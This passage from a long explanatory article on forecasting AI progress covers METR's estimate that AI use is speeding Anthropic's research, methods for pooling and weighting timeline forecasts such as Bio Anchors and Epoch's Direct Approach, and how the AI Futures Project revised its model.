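| Pace compared with before | Due to AI use | Pace without it | AI use as a share of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 2× | 0.8 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |

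Doubling the pace of capability progress without faster compute growth requires algorithmic efficiency to grow much faster. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, physical compute grows fourfold a year, and algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold. Effective compute then used to grow 12-fold a year. Doubling the pace requires 144-fold growth, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 36-fold a year. For 1.3 times the old pace, it has to grow only about sixfold. METR wrote that it would have found a large acceleration surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute. Either Anthropic's methods are improving extraordinarily fast, or the index rises more for each unit of effective compute than it used to. The index could rise more if training now concentrates on the kinds of tasks it measures.

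### How strong the attribution is

The direct evidence on AI use is weak. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered them quickly and because individual productivity isn't the same as company productivity. If researchers write code 12 times as fast but wait just as long for experiments to finish, the company speeds up by much less than 12 times.

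Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much coding agents raise research output from the amount of code merged, without relying on self-reports. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models he considered imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. For illustration, if 1% more code yields a third of a percent more research, eight times the code yields twice the research. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality is the easiest to doubt, since AI agents can produce a lot of code that a human would have written more briefly or not at all.

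METR's attribution therefore depends partly on ruling out other causes, which is risky when some are hard to see. Epoch AI attributed the previous acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI doing the research. A similar advance in training methods inside Anthropic would also raise the pace without faster compute growth. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that it may have underrated them. It gives two more reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up: the index favors tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

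The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR found no sign that limits on compute, data or algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

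Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own. The redactions weaken the estimates of each driver's contribution more than the estimate of pace, because METR could publish the growth of the index but not much of what it knew about the causes. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

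The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version. Her reading is reasonable, but the central estimate is about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so the company could be on either side of the threshold. The answer also depends on the baseline. If the 2024–2025 pace was unusually slow, it wasn't the fastest sustained rate, and the speed-up as the policy measures it is less than twofold.

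Anthropic's published figures may be no more reliable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public risk report understated the acceleration at the time. METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

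AI assistance contributes to progress largely by improving algorithms, so a structural model shouldn't treat it as one more factor to multiply by algorithmic efficiency. An efficiency estimate based on systems from 2026 already includes some of its effect, and doubling that estimate to account for AI assistance would count that part twice. A forecaster can either use efficiency growth from before October 2025 and add a separate term for AI assistance, or use recent growth without that term. The first option is better for a forecast in which AI assistance keeps increasing, but the forecaster would have to estimate the extra term from one company's short record.

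## Weighting forecasts by judgement

A forecaster can test rival growth curves against data from the same AI systems, but many long-range forecasts have no data in common. One might start from the computing power of the human brain, another from how rarely research programs achieve their most ambitious goals, and a third from a survey. They also predict events that haven't happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The forecaster therefore can't calculate weights from the forecasts' accuracy and has to choose them by judgement.

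### Making published forecasts comparable

Forecasts have to describe the same event before they are weighted, because wording alone can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. A forecaster interested in the first event should leave out forecasts of the second, or estimate the gap between the two and explain the estimate.

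Each forecast must then be converted into a curve that gives the probability of the event by any date. Most authors publish only two or three points. In a 2023 review of ten forecasts, Epoch AI filled the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long right tail. The fitted curve can misrepresent the forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted only the last two points, and the curve gave 24% by 2030. Epoch warned that the curve would miss important parts of his view.

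Old forecasts also need updating for the years that have passed without the event. Epoch's pool of five judgement-based forecasts gave 10% by 2025 and 25% by 2030. If the event hadn't happened by 2025, the chance by 2030 becomes

(25% − 10%) / (100% − 10%) = 17%

The next step is to set the weights and write down a reason for each. Track records are of limited help. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions. They describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the other groups did, and kept doing so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. That is a reason to favor the researchers when forecasting next year's benchmark scores, but nobody has yet shown how to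 turn short-range accuracy into weights for questions decades away.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The last choice is the formula that combines the curves. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling takes a weighted geometric mean of the odds:

linear: p = Σ w_i × p_i

logarithmic: p / (1 − p) = Π [p_i / (1 − p_i)]^(w_i)

Suppose two equally weighted forecasts give a 10% and a 60% probability that a capability will be reached by 2030. Linear pooling averages the probabilities and gives 35%. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1/9 and 3/2, which is 0.41, and converts it back to a probability, 0.41/1.41, or 29%. The two rules differ more when one forecast is extreme. If the lower forecast were 0.1%, linear pooling would still give 30%, but logarithmic pooling would give less than 4%. A single forecast of exactly zero makes the logarithmic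 result zero.

Linear pooling suits models with rival assumptions, because if each weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are right, the weighted average is the total probability of the event. Logarithmic pooling suits people who have all considered the same question as a whole. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the logarithmic pool's odds double too, so the order of updating and pooling doesn't change the result. In the example, both orders give 45%. With linear pooling, updating first gives 47% and pooling first gives 52%, unless the forecaster also shifts weight towards whoever gave the evidence a higher probability.

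Both rules combine the probabilities at each date, so the pooled median can differ from the average of the medians. Suppose one forecast spreads its probability evenly over the 20 years from the start of 2026 and another spreads it evenly over 100 years. Their medians are 2036 and 2076, which average 2056. But by late 2042 the cumulative probabilities are 83% and 17%, so the linear pool is at 50%. That puts its median 13 years before the average of the medians, because the narrower forecast accumulates probability faster. Logarithmic pooling of the odds at each date gives the same median here, since odds of 5 and 1/5 cancel out.

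### Bio Anchors as a weighted mixture

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), known as Bio Anchors, is probably the most influential forecast of this kind. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford that much.

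She started from the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she used an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, then allowed for AI being ten times less efficient than nature. There is no direct way to get from the compute that runs a brain to the compute that trains one, so she considered several analogies, or anchors. A summary by Epoch AI gives these approximate values:

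| Anchor | What sets the training compute | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Processing by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network | A network as powerful as the brain, with a short, medium or long horizon | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All processing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
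| None | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. It is unrelated to METR's time horizon. Training takes roughly H × 10^30 operations, where H is the horizon in seconds. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm.

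Each anchor has a probability distribution around its median, and the forecast is a linear pool:

P(transformative AI by year t) = Σ_k w_k × P(R_k ≤ C_t)

R_k is the compute required under anchor k, and C_t is the effective compute a developer can afford in year t. Cotra assumed that hardware prices would halve about every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

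The result was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The last row in the table capped the total at 90%. She reserved no similar weight for the possibility that all the anchors were too high.

### An error that all the anchors shared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with later data. Cotra was about right on spending and hardware prices, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%. If the sixfold estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite is right, her forecast was even further off.

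Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold gain a year, which on a logarithmic scale is less than half of a threefold gain. She then roughly halved this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system. Astral Codex Ten argues that the benchmark misled her because it was easy, and that methods improve faster on hard tasks, which leave more room for improvement.

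The Bio Anchors forecast can be called too late only by comparison with newer forecasts, since transformative AI hasn't arrived. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis with updated trends that puts the median around 2030. Astral Codex Ten calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but that is too strong, because the median in a large survey was 2047. The error in the forecast's input is much better established than any error in its date.

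Different weights on the anchors couldn't have corrected this error. If effective compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year, the wait for anchor k is

T_k = log(R_k / C₀) / log(g)

Cotra's growth rates for spending, prices and efficiency multiply to a yearly growth factor, g, of about 2.5. If efficiency triples each year instead, g is about 5.6. The table uses only each anchor's median, leaves out Cotra's limits on growth, and starts from an assumed 10^26 operations in 2025.

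| Anchor | Date if g is 2.5 | Date if g is 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2030 | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2040 | 2033 |
| Genome | 2043 | 2034 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2047 | 2036 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2053 | 2040 |
| Evolution | 2063 | 2045 |

Every wait shrinks by 48%, so the median wait of the mixture also shrinks by 48%, whatever the weights. With Cotra's weights, the median date moves from 2047 to 2036. Without correcting the growth rate, she could have reached 2036 only by overweighting the lifetime anchor, giving it at least half the weight instead of 5%.

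Averaging over growth rates would have helped. With half the weight on each, the median in this example is about 2040. Cotra's mixture covered requirements that differed by a factor of 10^13, but no comparable range of rates for algorithmic progress. Before trusting a mixture, a forecaster should therefore list the inputs that all its components share and check how much the forecast would change if each were wrong.

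### Averaging over reference classes

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors (2021) avoid estimating how much compute AGI needs. They treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and ask how likely the next ones are to succeed. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for this, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n failures. It assumes a 50% chance of success on the first trial, which is absurdly high for AGI. If the first trial instead has probability p, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

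m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

Suppose each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, counts as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success by 2036 is then 20% under Laplace's rule, 9% if p is 1/100 and 4% if p is 1/300.

The value of p comes from a reference class, a group of past developments that AGI might resemble. Since no class is obviously right, Davidson's method allows a forecaster to average over several and update their weights as trials fail. In the example, the probability of 64 straight failures was 61% under the class with p at 1/100 and 82% under the class with p at 1/300. Equal starting weights therefore become 42% and 58%, and the pooled chance of AGI by 2036 is 6%. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of those failures was only 1.5%, which nearly rules it out. The failures are only weak evidence for choosing between the two more plausible classes,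 so that choice is still a matter of judgement.

The definition of a trial matters just as much. If trials measure research effort instead of years, and the next 16 years contain as much effort as the previous 64, the 9% becomes 28%.

Epoch's review gives Davidson's forecast as a probability of 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Sarma and colleagues instead put its central estimates between the 2030s and the middle of the century, depending on the assumptions. Epoch's version is safer to use because it gives the probabilities. Davidson's method is a useful check on Bio Anchors because it doesn't depend on estimates of the brain's computing power.

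### The weights Epoch's staff chose

For its review, Epoch asked eight staff members how much they trusted each forecast. They weighted models and judgement-based forecasts separately.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
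| Count of major AI insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| **Models, linear pool** | 8% | 27% | 54% | |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 28% | 60% | 89% | 0.40 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 29% | 63% | 83% | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 24% | 44% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Survey of 738 AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 0.08 |
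| **Judgements, logarithmic pool** | 25% | 57% | 88% | |

The pooled medians were 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgements. Epoch calculated both pools from its fitted gamma curves, so they differ slightly from pools calculated from the table's numbers. For the models, the table's numbers give 6%, 29% and 51%.

The people whose weights were averaged disagreed widely. One gave Bio Anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The first person's weights imply a 41% chance by 2050, and the second's imply 16%. The pooling method matters less than the weights for 2050, since logarithmic pooling lowers the models' 29% only to 24%. Epoch wrote that the pooling method matters even more than the weights, which may be true of the distant tail. The judgement-based forecasts agree more closely, and the choice of pooling method changes their 2030 result by less than a percentage point.

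The exercise also did not fully meet the first step in the procedure, as Epoch acknowledged, because the forecasts define their events differently. Samotsvety predicted when an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. The brain emulation model predicts when researchers could simulate a whole human brain, which could come long after transformative AI. The model's 88% probability by 2100 is therefore for a different event, although its small weight limits the effect on the combined forecast.

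### Forecasts that share evidence

Averaging the two pools as if they were separate evidence would be a mistake. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of Bio Anchors, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models, so including all of them counts Bio Anchors more than once.

The cost of such overlap is easy to calculate. If n forecasts have the same error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

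variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Suppose each of ten forecasts is typically off by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by about three years. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by more than seven years, making it only about as accurate as an average of 1.8 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts with the same correlation could not bring the typical error below seven years.

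Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high. Sarma and colleagues write that the field relies heavily on a few compute-based frameworks, so agreement among forecasts could reflect shared blind spots. Forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives. Epoch AI produced both GATE and the Direct Approach, and many other forecasters use its data on compute and algorithms. An error in those data would affect models that look quite different.

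The same review nevertheless treats the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across "independent" methods. Between 2020 and early 2026, Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, and compute-based models moved earlier too. But the people who made these forecasts saw the same AI releases and often read one another's work. Their agreement shows that many people found the same evidence persuasive, so a forecaster should count that evidence only once.

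A forecaster can group forecasts by their main source of evidence and divide the weight among the groups first, as with near-copies of a growth curve. Cotra's model and her personal forecast would then share one group's weight. A forecaster can also look for methods whose errors should have different causes, even if those methods seem less convincing on their own. Semi-informative priors are valuable in a pool mainly for this reason.

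### Whether to publish explicit weights

Explicit weights let readers find the ones they disagree with and change them. Because Epoch published every respondent's weights, readers can see that trust in Bio Anchors alone accounts for most of the range from 16% to 41%. Forecasters who give only an overall impression also weight the evidence, but in a way that readers can't check.

The main objection is that the weights look more meaningful than they are. Linear pooling treats a weight of 0.50 as a 50% chance that a model's assumptions are right. But Epoch's staff knew the models they were rating were simplified, and Epoch warned readers not to take the weights as exact probabilities. The weights also leave no probability for explanations that nobody has modeled. Cotra partly addressed this by assigning 10% to "none of the above", but that covered only delays.

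Some forecasters therefore prefer to use models without averaging them. In Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most criticisms of Bio Anchors but still considers it useful for setting limits on plausible dates. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers compare a few coherent views of AI progress and look for plans that work under several of them. This is good advice for choosing among plans, but someone whose decision depends on a probability, such as an insurer setting a price or a government deciding how much to spend on an unlikely emergency, still has to give each view some weight.

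Publishing the weights does little harm if the separate forecasts appear beside the pooled one. A reader who sees only the pooled forecast of 27% by 2050 might assume that the models' separate forecasts were close to it, even though the two models with the most weight gave 47% and 11%.

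## Testing how much the forecast depends on models and priors

To find out which model, weight or guess a pooled probability depends on most, the forecaster changes one at a time and recalculates. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis.

### A test procedure

1. Choose one output, such as the chance that the 50% time horizon reaches four working weeks by a set date, and the probability at which a decision would change.
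2. Drop each model in turn and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one.
3. Add a plausible rival that the list left out.
4. Vary the prior weights over a grid and note where the output crosses the decision threshold.
5. In a structural model, change the path of each driver, for example by halving compute growth from 2028. Then change drivers in pairs, because their effects can multiply.
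6. Report the lowest and highest results next to the main one, along with the share of variance that lies between models.

It is best to choose the alternative models and the ranges for the priors before running the test, because someone who has already seen the results can make a forecast look robust by testing only small changes, or fragile by including implausible values.

The table applies steps 2 and 3 to the exponential, superexponential and logistic curves from the earlier example, with equal priors and weights from BIC. The added rival, a compute-slowdown curve, has matched the exponential so far, so it gets the same BIC, but it predicts only 32 hours at the target date.

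| Models included | Mean forecast | Chance of at least 160 hours | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 162 hours | 64% | 82% |
| Without the exponential | 224 hours | 87% | 74% |
| Without the superexponential | 54 hours | 0.4% | 63% |
| Without the logistic | 176 hours | 67% | 76% |
| All three and the slowdown curve | 116 hours | 51% | 88% |

The chance of a four-week horizon depends almost entirely on the weight on the superexponential curve, since the other curves almost never get there. If the superexponential curve has a prior of 0.1 and the other two original curves share the rest equally, the chance is 32%. It rises to 50% at a prior of 0.2 and 76% at a prior of 0.5. People who disagree about this forecast can therefore focus on whether superexponential growth deserves a prior above 0.2, rather than on the logistic curve.

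When differences between models account for a small share of the variance, the forecast may still depend a lot on which models are included. That share is lowest in the row where the forecast has moved furthest, because the two remaining curves happen to be closer together.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

The Direct Approach, a 2023 model from Epoch AI, forecasts transformative AI from four parts. In each simulation, transformative AI becomes achievable in the first year in which

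A × I × F > T

A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I is spending on the largest training run, F is the number of operations a dollar buys, and T is the effective compute required. Epoch draws the inputs from probability distributions, runs the model many times and calculates the share of simulations that have crossed the threshold by each year.

Spending and algorithmic efficiency can't grow forever, so Epoch gives each a ceiling:

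capped value = ceiling × (1 − e^(−uncapped value / ceiling))

When the uncapped trend reaches the ceiling, the capped value is at 63% of the ceiling. The ceiling for spending is a share of world output. At 2023 output, its 80% interval runs from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion.

The requirement T comes from an imagined test in which a judge tries to tell an AI's scientific writing from a human expert's. Epoch assumes that AI is transformative once the judge would need to read at least roughly a paper's length of text to tell them apart. Each token (a word or part of one) gives an ideal judge an average amount of evidence equal to L − E, the part of the scaling law's loss that more scale could still remove, so the number of tokens the judge needs is inversely proportional to L − E. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, so Epoch multiplies that number by a slowdown factor. With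 a text of 21,000 tokens and the median slowdown of 53, the AI has to be good enough that an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens to tell its writing from the expert's.

Epoch calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It came from a staff poll, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290. In the scaling law Epoch uses, L − E falls only as compute to the power −0.15, so this 29-fold range changes the required compute by more than nine orders of magnitude. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch then compresses the distribution towards 10^25 operations, which narrows the range to nearly seven orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year, as in one of the Bio Anchors calculations above, it takes about nine years to grow by seven orders of magnitude.

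### Putting other people's inputs into the model

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested a different part of the model. In 2022, the institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted, among other things, spending on the largest AI training runs and progress in algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar put those predictions into the Direct Approach and changed nothing else.

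| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, yearly gain | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
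| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending mattered most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The median moved by 16 or 29 years, even though the equations and the required compute stayed the same.

But the tournament forecasters didn't believe these results. In a survey afterwards, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070 and the median expert gave it 16%. With their inputs, the model gives 53% and 65%. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output rose more than 15% in a year, which is stricter than having enough compute to train it and may explain some of the gap. The rest must come from parts of the model that the test didn't change, such as the slowdown factor or the assumption that having the compute is sufficient. The 2065 forecast is therefore the output of Epoch's model with three numbers changed, not the superforecasters'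 own forecast.

Some of the shift also comes from the wording of a question. Tournament participants were asked how much more efficiently developers could train an image classifier to match a 2012 system. A few expected little progress because researchers had stopped submitting entries to the leaderboard for that task, a reason unrelated to how fast language models improve. Cotra's estimate in Bio Anchors relied on the same kind of evidence and was also too low.

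Later data have given much more support to Epoch's inputs. Genewein and colleagues put growth in investment at about 150% a year, and most estimates of algorithmic progress are now threefold or higher. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. The Direct Approach's high sensitivity to its inputs showed where better evidence would help, not that Epoch had chosen them badly.

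Epoch has since changed the inputs itself, and its page now gives a median of 2029. Part of that change came from reinterpreting existing data. In October 2023, Epoch raised its estimate of spending growth by following the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. The growth rates in the page's text also differ from those in its technical appendix, where the formula still matches the old range. A reader who wanted to repeat the test would first have to find out which rates produced the 2029 median.

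### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its forecasts several times in public, so outsiders can see which changes mattered. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages. The first, in which AI takes over coding, ends with an Automated Coder that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The second, in which AI acquires research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher that makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence or run short of compute.

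To date the Automated Coder, the original version extends METR's time horizon to the length the authors think full coding automation requires. It adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI speeding up research. It also has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the last. Then n doublings take

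d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

or simply d × n if r is 1. In the model, r applies to effective compute, but the arithmetic is the same if effective compute grows steadily. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, sets d at 4.3 months and counts 2,000 hours to a working year. The authors have at different times used all three of the requirements shown.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | Constant | Each doubling 10% slower |
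|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 months | 37 months | 54 months |
| 3 years | 28 months | 44 months | 70 months |
| 125 years | 35 months | 67 months | 146 months |

If doublings get quicker, the required horizon hardly matters, because the projected horizon becomes infinite after 43 months and so passes any requirement by then. If doublings get slower, the same disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast by more than seven years. Varying only the required horizon, with r fixed at 0.9, would therefore have made the forecast look stable.

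One user of the model's website tried this by making every doubling equally hard. This moved the forecast for the Automated Coder to 2042, more than ten years after the model's median of late 2030 under co-author Eli Lifland's settings.

A critic had raised the same problem with the group's earlier model, described in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). He mainly objected that the early dates depended heavily on superexponential growth, and that neither the data nor the supporting arguments justified the model's particular curve. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that he had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them and paid him $500. They denied that his criticisms overturned their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. In May 2025, Lifland had already moved his forecast somewhat later and added an appendix on how much the superexponential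 assumption mattered.

The argument for the assumption is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon is infinite. This is a fair reason to expect r to fall below 1 at some point, but it doesn't show that r is below 1 now, or how far below. We can't yet tell from METR's data either. The critic was right about what drove the model, but that doesn't mean its dates are wrong.

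### Separating new data from new assumptions

When a forecast moves, readers tend to assume that something happened in the world. Often the forecaster has changed the model.

| Revision | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later | New assumptions about how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New data and a lower required horizon |
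| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods and some new evidence |
| November 2026 | Lifland's Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027 | Mostly METR's findings at Anthropic |

The authors wrote in December that changes to the model had shifted their views more than the previous eight months of evidence had. They also acknowledged that they had data for only some of the parameters and had set the rest by intuition.

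The April revision in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed both the data and the model. One change cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings. At a steady 4.3 months per doubling, that is 6.8 months, or over a third of the forecast's shift of about a year and a half. The change accounts for less of the shift if later doublings are quicker. The clean way to separate the two causes is to run the old model on the new data and then the new model on the old data.

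By August the AI Futures Project had decided that the time horizon was a weak basis for the forecast, since nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to full coding automation. It added two alternatives, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Each author gave the three methods weights, and the model mixed their results. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so

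months to go = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Each of the other rows changes one of these estimates to another value the authors discussed, except the last row, which changes two.

| Estimate changed | Months to go | Automated Coder |
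|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift 4 and doubling time 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The forecast depends less on the required uplift, which is a guess about the future, than on how much AI helps engineers today. That is encouraging, because a company could measure today's uplift in an experiment. The current uplift value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and the value of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards.

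All three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak support, because the same person had chosen the parameters for each method and all three fed into the same model of compute and research. The authors conceded that they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

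### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the central estimates in METR's report on Anthropic imply that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. Their August model had given a probability below 4% to this much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the group's most aggressive.

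They then kept the old model and its parameter distributions but discarded every simulation that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. This comes close to the clean test described above, because only the data changed. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the simulations that met both conditions than in most of those that reached 1.7.

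Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and reached no firm conclusion about why the August model had been wrong.

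The filtered result assumes the 1.7 is exact. If AI's share is kept at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total pace corresponds to an AI multiplier between 1.2 and 2.1. At the bottom of that range, AI would contribute no more in November than the filter assumed for May.

A forecaster also has to choose between doubting the old model and doubting the measurement. Suppose METR would report a number this high 60% of the time if the true multiplier were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability that the multiplier really is that high rises only to

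(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.15) = 14%

Anyone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have concluded that METR was probably mistaken. The forecasters instead concluded that their model was probably mistaken, which is reasonable because it relies largely on guesses. But if they distrust the model, they should also give its February date less weight and the simpler extrapolations more.

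Those extrapolations span only about a year, but most of them use data from Anthropic, and several use its employees' reports or its own indices. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders mostly can't judge how convincing those data are because of the redactions in METR's report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, bases his less dramatic view on OpenAI and Google, and uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable detail. The two sides are partly describing different companies, so removing all the Anthropic data would reveal more than removing any one method.

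Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates was right but went a little too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that the forecasters should have made the shift months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally. If he is right, the August forecast was stable more because the forecasters were slow to update than because the evidence for it was solid.

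### A checklist for judging a published forecast

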